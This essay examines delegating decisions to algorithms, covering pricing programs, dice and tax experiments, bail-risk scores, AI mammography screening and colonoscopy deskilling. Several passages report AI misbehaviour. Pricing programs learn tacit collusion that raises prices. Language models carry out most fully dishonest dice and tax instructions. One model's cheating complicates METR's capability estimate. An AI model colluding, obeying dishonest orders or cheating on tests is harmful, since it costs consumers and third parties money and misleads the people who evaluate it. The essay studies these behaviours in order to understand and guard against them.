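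The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from German petrol stations, which Assad and colleagues studied in 2024. According to Werner's summary, profit margins in markets with two or three stations rose when competing stations began to use pricing algorithms. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) adds that margins rose only in markets with more than one station. Software can also raise margins by predicting demand better, but that should help a station with no competitors too, so weaker competition is the more likely explanation. The companies keep their software secret, so nobody outside them can test whether it punishes price cuts as Calvano's programs did.

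### A rule written for people

In most cases the programs would not have broken the law. *Learning to Charge More* explains that the law on collusion requires an agreement, so firms that keep prices high without communicating are generally acting legally. The American cases so far have involved people who did agree. In one, sellers of posters on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote code to carry out the deal.

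Competition authorities have tolerated silent coordination partly because they think people find it extremely hard. A ban on agreements works well enough if people can seldom collude without one. The ban is much less useful against programs that can collude without an agreement, and telling such a program to obey competition law would not necessarily lower its prices.

A bill that US Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced in 2024 has the same difficulty. It would ban pricing algorithms that can facilitate collusion by using competitors' non-public data, but Calvano's programs used only past prices, which a seller on Amazon can look up. The bill would also create an audit tool for enforcers, which could be more useful against such programs.

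Someone who wants competitive prices has to include that in the algorithm's goal. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (2024) does this by adding a penalty to the Q-learning formula, and a large enough penalty removes the collusion. The size needed depends on the market, so whoever sets the penalty must already have a fair idea of what competitive prices would be. A firm also has little reason to add a penalty that lowers its own profit.

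Regulators can test a pricing program in a way they can't test a manager. Calvano and colleagues suggest that they obtain a firm's software and run it in a copy of the market. They could force a price cut, as the researchers did, and see what follows. *Learning to Charge More* warns that high prices can also arise without any punishment, and this test would miss those.

### Reporting dice rolls through a machine

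In the pricing simulations, the person who set the goal had not asked for collusion. A vague goal can also suit someone who would rather not say what they want. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a standard experiment on cheating. Participants saw ten rolls of a die, reported each one, and earned one cent for every spot they reported. The true rolls totalled 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

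Some of the 597 people in the first study reported the rolls themselves. The others had to delegate the reports to a machine in one of three ways:

- They wrote a rule stating what number to report for each possible roll.
- They chose the data that would train the machine. One set of examples was honest, one contained only sixes, and one exaggerated some of the rolls.
- They set a goal on a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

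A second study let people choose whether to delegate, and about half did, whichever method they were offered. The two studies had nearly identical results.

| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| By writing rules | About 75% |
| By choosing training data | About 50% |
| By setting a goal | About 15% |

A different dial might have given a figure some way from 15 per cent, because Köbis and colleagues counted people as honest only if they left the dial at the accuracy end. Someone who moved it one notch towards profit counted as a partial cheat. But honesty did fall sharply. The pattern was the same when the researchers relabelled the dial, and when they compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into groups.

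The machine behind the dial simply changed the true rolls until they added up to the total that matched the dial's setting. It had no discretion, so the result reflects the choices of the people who used it. Köbis and colleagues think people asked for more cheating with the dial because turning it towards profit doesn't require spelling out a lie, as writing "if the die shows 1, report 6" does.

When people wrote instructions in ordinary language instead, about 25 per cent asked for some cheating, much the same as with rules. They asked for it about as often whether the instructions were for a machine or another person. People behaved worse when the controls let them avoid saying what they wanted, so the experiments don't show that people simply behave worse with machines. Software designers can decide whether to offer such controls.

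### Who carries out a dishonest order

The researchers then passed the written instructions to human agents and to language models. The human agents earned a bonus for following the instructions. A second experiment replaced the dice with a tax return. People earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35 per cent of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary of the research from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, gives the share of fully dishonest instructions that each kind of agent carried out.

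| Task | Human agents | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Dice | 42% | 93% |
| Tax return | 26% | 61% |

People and machines both followed honest instructions more than 96 per cent of the time. When asked to cheat fully at dice, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79 per cent of the time. The difference between people and machines did not come from the wording, because people also refused instructions written for machines, and machines still complied with those written for people.

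Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings. In the dice task, a general reminder that dishonesty violates "principles of fairness and integrity" had little effect on the three newer models, which still gave mostly dishonest responses. The most effective warning was a specific prohibition, "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances", placed at the end of the user's instructions. It was much less effective in the model's standing instructions, where a company would normally put its rules.

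All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and their successors may refuse at different rates. Cheating still complicates the measurement of current models. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, found that its estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability depended heavily on how it scored the model's cheating.

### What to spell out, and for whom

An employer can usually just tell an accountant to keep the tax bill low. The accountant knows that this doesn't include hiding income, and may refuse if the employer asks for it. Someone who gives a machine the same goal should list the specific things it may not do, since a general appeal to honesty did so little in the dice game. The instructions should also cover what to do when the goal and the rules conflict, such as stopping to ask, which a person would often do without being told.

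Nobody can list every forbidden act in advance, and even a sensible list may not be enough. The pricing programs did nothing that such a list would have banned, since each only chose a price. A firm using such a program has to specify the result it will not accept, such as margins well above those in similar markets, and check for it regularly. Before using the program with real customers, the firm can also test it against a simulated competitor that cuts its price.

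Human agents would not have supplied everything that was missing either. Werner's players had the same goal as the programs, and with practice they too kept prices well above the competitive level. In the dice game, people fully carried out 42 per cent of fully dishonest orders for a small bonus. That was still far less than GPT-4, which fully carried out about 93 per cent. The gap might be narrower in an office, where someone who refuses an order can lose a job and not just a few cents.

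## Deciding who is released before trial

In American courts, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Judges make millions of these decisions a year, each based on a prediction of whether the defendant, if released, would miss a court date or commit a crime. A judge who jails someone never learns how that person would have behaved outside, whereas a pricing program receives data on its profit after every price it sets. Mistakes in either direction do harm. A released defendant may hurt someone. People held before trial are more likely to plead guilty and to lose their jobs and homes, according to Hell Gate's *NYC Judges Have a Tool to Help Them Rule on Pretrial Detention*.

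### What a judge finds out

Selective feedback means learning the outcomes only of cases decided a certain way. A judge can learn that she was too lenient when a defendant she released fails to return to court, but she can't learn that she was too harsh, because she never sees whether a defendant she jailed would have returned.

The café rule shows how this can distort learning. Suppose a new judge expects 20 per cent of defendants with a certain kind of record to miss court, and suppose she is right. She releases people as long as she puts their risk below 50 per cent. The first one she releases misses court. With a learning rate of 0.5, her estimate rises to

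0.2 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.6

She now jails everyone with such a record, so she can't learn from her own cases whether they would have returned, and her estimate stays too high. If the first defendant had returned, her estimate would have fallen to 0.1, which is also wrong, but she would have kept releasing people and later cases would have corrected it. A real judge would probably change her mind less after one case, but her own cases would still correct only the mistakes that lead her to release people.

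A model trained on court records has the same gap, since the records don't show what jailed defendants would have done if released. But the records come from many judges. If one judge jails a certain kind of defendant and another releases them, the model can learn from the second judge's cases, which the first judge may never hear about. If every judge jails that kind of defendant, neither the model nor the judges can learn how they behave when released.

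### When experience can be trusted

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and others whose intuition was impressively good. In their 2009 paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they set out to map their disagreements and found that they mostly agreed. For experience to produce reliable intuition, they argued, the situation must contain cues that predict what will happen, and people must have had the opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

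Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some of them could tell a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test showed it, but at first they could not say how. Researchers asked them about particular babies and identified the signs they had used, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so infected them. Because his predictions came true, he must have thought he was an excellent diagnostician. Confidence is therefore a poor sign of skill, and Kahneman and Klein advise looking at the conditions in which someone learned.

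Bail judges get plenty of practice, but they have weak cues and poor feedback. Many people with worrying records come back to court, and some with clean records do not. Feedback on a release can take months, and judges never find out what a jailed defendant would have done. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that put court judges among the professionals who performed poorly despite their experience, along with stockbrokers and clinical psychologists. Livestock judges and chess masters were among those who did well. The review covered court judges in general, so it is only indirect evidence about bail decisions.

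Statistical methods are more likely than people to find weak cues, and they give each cue the same weight every time. A review of 136 comparisons, mostly from psychology and medicine, found that formulas beat professionals in 63, did about as well in 65 and did worse in eight. In an older experiment, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, then built a simple formula to imitate each clinician. The formulas were based only on the clinicians' own judgements, but they were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated because they removed the clinicians' inconsistency.

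### Comparing judges with a model

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues ran the best-known test on bail in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They trained a model on New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, using only information that judges had at the hearing, such as the charge and the defendant's criminal record. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the main outcome the model predicted was failure to appear, which the researchers count as crime.

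The model is a set of decision trees. Each tree sorts defendants with a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether they have missed court before, and assigns a number to each resulting group. Training adds the trees one at a time, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. A defendant's predicted risk comes from adding up their numbers across all the trees.

Kleinberg and colleagues had no outcomes for jailed defendants, so they could not check the model's predictions for those people directly. They instead used differences in leniency between judges. Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants, and the lenient judges' records contain outcomes for many people whom the strict judges would have jailed.

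In this invented example, two judges each receive 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge jails 10 and releases 90, of whom nine miss court. The strict judge jails 20 and releases 80, of whom seven miss court. The researchers use the model to rank the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by risk. Jailing the ten riskiest as well would bring the total jailed to 20, the same as under the strict judge, and the outcomes of the remaining 80 are on record. Suppose five of those ten had missed court. Then only four of the remaining 80 did, compared with seven of the 80 the strict judge released.

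Another comparison holds the number of missed court dates equal. To reduce it from nine to the strict judge's seven, the model has to jail two of the people who missed court. If two of the three riskiest people missed court, the model can do this by jailing only three more people than the lenient judge.

| Who decides | Jailed | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 10 | 90 | 9 |
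| Strict judge | 20 | 80 | 7 |
| Lenient judge, then model, with the strict judge's jailing rate | 20 | 80 | 4 |
| Lenient judge, then model, with the strict judge's missed dates | 13 | 87 | 7 |

The method can show which additional people to jail, but not what would happen if the model released people whom even the lenient judge had jailed. A citywide policy would have to release some of these people, so an estimate of its effects depends partly on assumptions about what they would do.

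In one such simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that ranking defendants by the model's predictions could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. However, no judge released anyone on the model's advice, and real judges might follow it only some of the time.

### Aims the model was not scored on

A judge who seems to predict badly may have a different goal from the one being measured. She might jail a man accused of beating his partner even though he is almost certain to return to court, because she cares more about violence than about missed hearings. Scoring her on missed hearings would then count a deliberate choice as a mistake. Or she might accept somewhat more risk in order to reduce racial inequality.

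Kleinberg and colleagues checked both possibilities. They found that using the model's rankings reduced every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, and could also reduce racial disparities in jailing at the same time. These results address the two aims they tested well, but they don't cover cases where a judge releases a defendant because the defendant is the only person looking after a sick parent, which the data probably don't record.

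Other evidence makes racial fairness an unlikely explanation for judges' errors in general. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) estimated that about two-thirds of the gap between white and Black release rates in New York City would remain if the two groups had the same risk of misconduct. A study by the Data Collaborative for Justice, described in Hell Gate, also found that the city's judges were more likely to ignore a recommendation to release when the defendant was Black.

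The economist Ashesh Rambachan, in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024), derived a more general test for mistakes that does not require knowing how a judge weighs the harm of jailing people against the harm of crime. A judge who predicts accurately and has a fixed limit on the risk she will accept releases people below the limit and jails people above it, so the people she releases should be safer, on average, than those she jails.

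Suppose two groups of defendants have the same age, race and charge, and differ only in how often they have missed court before. The judge cares about that record only as a sign of risk. In the first group, 30 per cent of the defendants she releases miss court. In the second, evidence from more lenient judges suggests that at most 20 per cent of those she jails would have missed court. No single limit on risk can explain both decisions, and neither can a special concern about age, race or charge, since these are the same in both groups. She must therefore have misjudged the risk.

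Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports that Rambachan applied the test to New York City judges and estimated that at least 20 per cent of them make systematic mistakes of this kind. The true share could be higher, because a judge can predict badly without producing a contradiction clear enough for the test to detect. The estimate also depends on Rambachan having correctly assumed which characteristics matter to judges only as signs of risk.

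But judges also respond to things other than risk. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants just before they faced re-election. They returned to their usual habits shortly after the election, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed throughout. The judges may have been protecting themselves from blame for a crime by someone they had released.

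### When judges overrule a score

Most courts that use a risk score still let the judge decide, in the hope that he or she will notice what the score leaves out. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested whether judges do this in a large mid-Atlantic city. The law there allows judges to consider only the risk of a missed court date or a new arrest, which makes mistakes easier to define.

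The city's score is much simpler than Kleinberg's model. It adds up points for factors such as age, past convictions and pending charges, converts the totals into two ratings from 1 to 6, and turns the ratings into a recommendation. It still predicts misconduct nearly as well as the kind of model Kleinberg used. For this decision, consistent rules based on many people's outcomes seem to matter more than a sophisticated way of learning.

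Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the score at that judge's own release rate:

Δ = M(judge) − M(score)

M(judge) is the share of the judge's released defendants who miss court or are arrested again. M(score) is what that share would have been if she had released the same number of defendants, choosing those with the lowest predicted risk. If a judge ranks defendants by risk as the score does and overrules it only to release more of them, her Δ is zero. A positive Δ means that her overrides led to more misconduct than releasing the same number of people by score would have.

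M(score) is hard to measure, again because some of the people the score would release were in jail. Angelova and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes by comparing judges. In an invented example, one judge releases 80 per cent of the defendants with a certain score, and 10 per cent of those released misbehave. A second judge releases 90 per cent of defendants with that score, and 12 per cent of those released misbehave. Extending this trend to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimate of 14 per cent for the whole group.

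The estimate depends on this extension being about right, though other ways of making it gave similar results. Without it, the researchers would have to allow for anything from all jailed defendants behaving well if released to all behaving badly, and the share of judges doing worse than the score could be anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent.

By comparing judges, the researchers found that 90 per cent did worse than the score when they overruled it. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent of the usual rate. Nearly 70 per cent of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent offences, so the judges are unlikely to have been simply concentrating on the worst crimes.

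The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the score. They were similar to their colleagues in demographics and politics and had about as many years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Their similar experience fits Kahneman and Klein's view that years of practice without good feedback need not produce skill.

Both groups of judges used the information in the score in much the same way, but they differed in how they used information the score lacked. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the recorded facts alone, much as Goldberg had done with his clinicians. The stronger judges did better than the model of their own decisions, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs, so what the weaker judges added to the recorded facts was mostly noise.

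In a survey, the stronger judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether defendants could afford bail, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. In court, the weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to warning signs that predict more.

The weaker judges also reacted strongly to vivid events. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became much more likely to jail other, low-risk defendants, with no detectable change in the misconduct rate. This is trial and error with too high a learning rate, meaning that a single case changes later decisions too much. The arrest is almost no help in predicting what the next defendant will do, but a judge is likely to remember it and will have no comparable memory of jailing someone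 unnecessarily.

The evidence about the stronger judges' methods is only suggestive, because the researchers did not train anyone to use those methods. It still weakens the case for removing judges altogether, since a court that always followed the score would lose the decisions in which judges improved on it.

### Advice that changes the decision

A recommendation can change what judges do even when it adds no new prediction. The economist Alex Albright studied a natural experiment in Kentucky. Judges there already received risk scores when, in June 2011, the state began recommending leniency in cases below a certain score. Lenient decisions in borderline cases rose by 30 to 40 per cent. One explanation is that judges fear blame less when they can point to a recommendation.

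McKay (2025) notes in *Who decides?* that many states now use algorithms to predict misconduct before trial. The Kentucky decisions date from 2011 to 2013, according to *Algorithmic Help* (Plausibly Exogenous newsletter, 2023), so the effect may be larger or smaller today. But a court can't assume that a score won't change judges' behaviour just because they are free to ignore it. Whoever chooses the cut-off for leniency takes over part of the decision.

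### Why a supervisor may never learn

A judge may work with a score for years without finding out whether it is better than she is. Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan, of the business school ESMT Berlin, built a mathematical model that explains how this can happen. In ESMT Berlin's summary, a doctor supervises a machine that recommends whether to take a biopsy, a tissue sample that shows whether a patient has a disease. If the doctor follows the machine's advice to take one, she learns from the result whether the machine was right and adjusts her trust in it, but if she decides against a biopsy, she gets no result and learns nothing about the machine.

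A doctor's trust in a machine determines which results she sees, and those results in turn shape her trust. If she starts out doubtful, she overrules the machine often and gets little of the evidence that could change her mind. People may also overrule machines because they judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than their own. De Véricourt and Gurkan's mathematical model shows that a doctor can keep misusing a good machine even without this bias, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

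For a bail judge, the outcomes arrive as follows.

| Score recommends | Judge decides | What the judge finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | Whether the defendant behaved |
| Release | Jail | Nothing |
| Jail | Release | Whether the defendant behaved |
| Jail | Jail | Nothing |

When a judge disagrees with the score, she sees the result only if she releases someone it recommended jailing. Those results can easily mislead her. Suppose the score recommends jail for ten people who each have a 40 per cent chance of missing court, and she releases them all. About six will come back. She may conclude that the score was wrong six times out of ten, although its estimate of their risk was right. When she jails people the score recommended releasing, she never finds out that some of them would have come back, which would have been evidence in the score's favour.

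Chance would make the comparison difficult even if she saw every outcome. If 16 per cent of a judge's released defendants misbehave, the standard error of that rate after n releases is

√(0.16 × 0.84 / n)

After 200 releases, the sampling error is about 2.6 percentage points, which is larger than the average harm from overrides in the city Angelova and colleagues studied. It takes about 2,000 releases to reduce the error to 0.8 points. Someone who combines the records of many judges can detect a difference that no single judge could reliably notice in her own work.

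### A fair test before delegating

A court considering whether to let a model make these decisions first has to write down what it wants from them, including how much worse a violent crime is than a missed hearing. If it waits until after the model has been compared with judges, supporters of either can explain away a bad result by appealing to some other aim. Defendants may also be owed reasons for being jailed, and a test of accuracy can't measure whether they get them.

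The court should compare the model and the judges at the same release rate, because jailing more people usually reduces misconduct even if the model chooses them badly. The comparison also needs credible estimates of how the people judges jailed would have behaved if released. These can come from differences in leniency between judges or from a randomized experiment. In an experiment, the court could randomly release some borderline defendants whom it would otherwise have jailed. This is easier to defend than jailing people at random, although it still exposes the public to some risk.

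The benefit of using a model also depends on whose decisions it replaces. In the mid-Atlantic city, automatic decisions would have been better than the average judge's but not better than those of the best tenth of judges. A court with enough records could let judges overrule the score only if their past overrides had reduced misconduct. It would have to check this on new cases, since some judges will look skilled by luck. A court that plans to keep judges in charge should test the judges and the model together, because Kentucky's judges changed their behaviour when the advice changed.

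One successful test is not enough, because laws, policing and the people being arrested all change. Kahneman and Klein accept that algorithms should replace human judgement in some tasks, but want people to keep monitoring them, and warn that supervisors become less watchful when a machine is in charge. Full delegation would also make monitoring harder. Economists could test the model in New York because some judges released people whom others would have jailed. If courts applied one model's rule to every case, they would release nobody similar to the people they jailed, so they couldn't detect the model's mistakes about those people. A court could avoid this by varying the cut-off for release slightly from case to case, so that it still released some people just above the usual risk limit and could see how they behaved.

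## Reading mammograms and colonoscopies with AI

A judge never learns whether a defendant she jailed would have returned to court, but if a radiologist clears a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) that shows an early cancer, the cancer will probably be found later. If it appears before the next screening is due, doctors call it an interval cancer. Screening programmes count these cancers, so selective feedback is less of a problem than in bail decisions. Researchers in Sweden used the count to test AI in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women.

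### One reader or two

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite an estimate that two readers find 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than one. The second reading roughly doubles the work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

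The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested a way to avoid most second readings. It ran at four screening sites in southwest Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. After each woman's mammogram, software randomly assigned her to the usual reading by two readers or to AI-supported reading.

In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer, and about a tenth of mammograms received each score. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, Transpara also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists were supposed to examine the mammogram themselves before displaying these marks.

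The clinics let the AI decide whether a second radiologist would read a mammogram. Radiologists still read every mammogram and decided which women to recall for more tests, and a lone reader could refer a difficult case to a meeting of two colleagues. The clinics came close to delegating recall only for the riskiest 1 per cent of women, because radiologists had instructions to recall them unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

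*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. Counting the interval cancers took another two years, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported them.

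| Result | AI-supported reading | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported reading found 29 per cent more cancers per 1,000 women with 44 per cent fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The researchers designed the trial to check that interval cancers would not rise by more than 20 per cent. The AI group's rate was 0.88 times the other group's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. That range is entirely below 1.20, so the method met this limit. But the range also includes 1, so the trial does not show that AI reduced interval cancers.

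Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers that screening found. The interval cancer rates correspond to 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other, which gives

338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5% and 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

The two groups were almost the same size, but the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the drop in interval cancers should have been much larger. Some would probably have turned up at the next screening. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. Hernström and colleagues give some reassurance, since the extra invasive cancers were mainly small ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and the AI group had no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancer, the kind most likely to be harmless. But the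 trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

The trial also tested several changes together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Radiologists in the AI group saw the scores and the marks, and they did fewer second readings. A clinic that used the score only to reduce the number of readings, without showing the marks, could not count on the same results.

### A model that recognised the hospital

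Transpara's developers used more than 200,000 examinations to train and test it, including more than 10,000 cancers confirmed by biopsy. Training strengthens any pattern that helps predict the right answer, even if it is unrelated to disease. A pattern that works in the training data but fails elsewhere is called a shortcut.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), John Zech and colleagues trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of the NIH X-rays. A network could also identify which of the two institutions an X-ray came from more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Metal markers that technicians place beside the patient may have helped it do so.

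A simplified example shows how much a model could gain from this without learning anything about lungs. Suppose hospital A supplies 1,000 X-rays, 340 of them with pneumonia, and hospital B supplies 1,000, ten of them with pneumonia. A model gives every X-ray from A a high score and every X-ray from B a low one. Of the 350 X-rays with pneumonia, 97.1 per cent come from A, and of the 1,650 without it, 60 per cent come from B. If ties count as half, the model's AUC (here, the chance that an X-ray with pneumonia outscores one without) is

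0.971 × 0.6 + ½ × (0.971 × 0.4 + 0.029 × 0.6) ≈ 0.79

At a third hospital, every X-ray would get the same score and the AUC would be 0.5, no better than guessing.

Zech's networks had also learned something about pneumonia. The network trained on X-rays from both institutions had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those institutions and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University. To test whether differences between hospitals partly explained this drop, the researchers made pneumonia ten times as common in one institution's training X-rays as in the other's. The network then did better on X-rays from those two institutions, but not on those from Indiana.

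Later models still take shortcuts, at least on exam questions. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Yu Gu and colleagues tested leading general-purpose models of the time, including GPT-5, on medical questions that came with images. The models often chose the right answer even after the researchers removed the image, so they must have relied on the wording of the question or on what is usually associated with it. Newer models have since replaced these, and exam questions differ from clinical work, but the result makes a high score on such a test poor evidence that a model can read a scan.

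The evidence on mammograms is better. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares AUC values from Norway's screening programme. A newer version of the program apparently used in MASAI reached 0.928, two other commercial models reached 0.928 and 0.921, and a model trained on Norwegian mammograms reached 0.925. If the commercial models had relied heavily on quirks of the hospitals that supplied their training data, the Norwegian model should have had a clear advantage. The comparison can't rule out shortcuts that also work in Norway.

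Even someone who accepts tested accuracy without an explanation therefore has to ask where the test took place. MASAI is strong evidence for clinics like the Swedish ones, but all its mammograms came from one manufacturer's machines. A hospital with different machines should first test the program on its own past mammograms, for which it already knows who had cancer.

### How radiologists miss cancers

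Radiologists are unlikely to mistake a hospital's metal marker for a sign of disease, because they know what the marker is for, but they have other weaknesses. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists reading hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. In *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) notes that vigilance declines with tiredness, interruptions and heavy caseloads, while a program gives the same output for the same image at any hour.

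In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women who later had interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in 37 cases (31 per cent). This may exaggerate how many a careful first reader could have caught, because signs are easier to see in known cancer cases. They saw nothing suspicious in the other 82, so more careful reading alone would not prevent most interval cancers.

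A tired radiologist and a program that has learned a shortcut will tend to fail on different mammograms, so there is good reason to use both. But the radiologist's judgement is no longer independent once she has seen the program's output. Sánchez cites experiments in which readers became much less accurate when the AI gave a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In another experiment, faulty advice misled even doctors trained in how AI works. If the program gives a low score to a mammogram with a cancer, that score may therefore both cancel the second reading and reassure the only radiologist who reads it.

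### Who should choose the machine's cases

In the MASAI trial, people set the rule that two radiologists would read any mammogram the program scored 10, and the program then sorted the mammograms. A clinic could instead have radiologists look at each mammogram first and pass any they preferred not to judge to the program. Doctors might well prefer that, since it leaves them in charge.

In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (2022), Andreas Fügener and colleagues had people and an AI classify ordinary images, and compared letting the AI pass images to people with letting people pass images to the AI. The AI was more accurate on average. When it chose which images to pass on, the two together did better than the AI alone, even if the people were not very good at the task. People gained little when they made that choice themselves.

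Dislike of the AI did not explain this. People sensibly tried to keep the images they could classify and pass on the rest, but they misjudged which were which. To illustrate how much that matters, suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly and a person classifies 70.

- The model keeps the 80 images it is surest of and gets 76 right. It passes on the other 20, of which it would have got four right, and the person gets 12 right. Together they score 88.
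- The person passes on 20 images, but her sense of difficulty is no better than chance. She gets 70 per cent of the remaining 80 right, which is 56, and the model gets 80 per cent of the 20 right, which is 16. Together they score 72, less than the model alone.

The participants were not radiologists, and experts may judge their own limits better. But Kahneman and Klein found that people need quick, clear feedback before their intuitions become reliable, and that probably applies to intuitions about which cases are hard. A radiologist may not hear about a missed cancer for two years, if at all.

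For screening, it is therefore better to have the program sort the cases and people set the cut-off. But the program misjudges some cases too. In the comparison of versions, the newer one scored 93.5 per cent of the cancers found at screening as 10, up from 87.1 per cent with the older one. Both versions gave that score to only about 45 per cent of interval cancers, so under MASAI's rule more than half of the women with those cancers would have had only one reader.

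A clinic can check what it misses this way by sending a small random sample of low-scoring mammograms to a second radiologist, who should not see the score. This is like a court releasing a few defendants it would normally jail, but much easier to defend because it only requires some extra reading.

### When people and AI do worse together

For *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone gathered 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating content went better. Adding the AI tended to help when people were better than the AI, but adding people tended to make the result worse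 when the AI was better.

This fits Fügener's finding. Someone who works with a more accurate program has to know when to overrule it, and overruling it wrongly lowers accuracy. But the experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and in most of them people took advice on every case instead of dividing the cases with the program.

Later research has refined this picture without overturning it. Sánchez concludes that AI has improved doctors' results in narrow detection tasks, such as finding a tumour in an image, but not in open-ended diagnosis. The conclusion about diagnosis rests on a single randomised trial with written cases, in which doctors scored 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, so the doctors had access to better answers but mostly failed to benefit from them. Doctors might fare differently with a newer model, and written cases leave out questioning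 and examining the patient.

MASAI shows that people and AI together can beat the standard way of working. Vaccaro's question is whether they also beat whichever of the two does better alone. MASAI can't show that, because no group of women had their mammograms read only by the program. Giving the program the final word on recalls would require a separate trial.

### Looking without the machine

Swedish radiologists read fewer mammograms when they used AI, and doctors in Poland have provided some evidence of what can happen to a skill when people use it less. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI tools are meant to raise the rate by marking suspected growths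 on the live video.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction and the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each centre after the change. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

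| Period | AI | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool arrived | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the tool arrived | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After the tool arrived | On | 734 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower than before. Even with the tool on, the detection rate was no higher than before the tool arrived.

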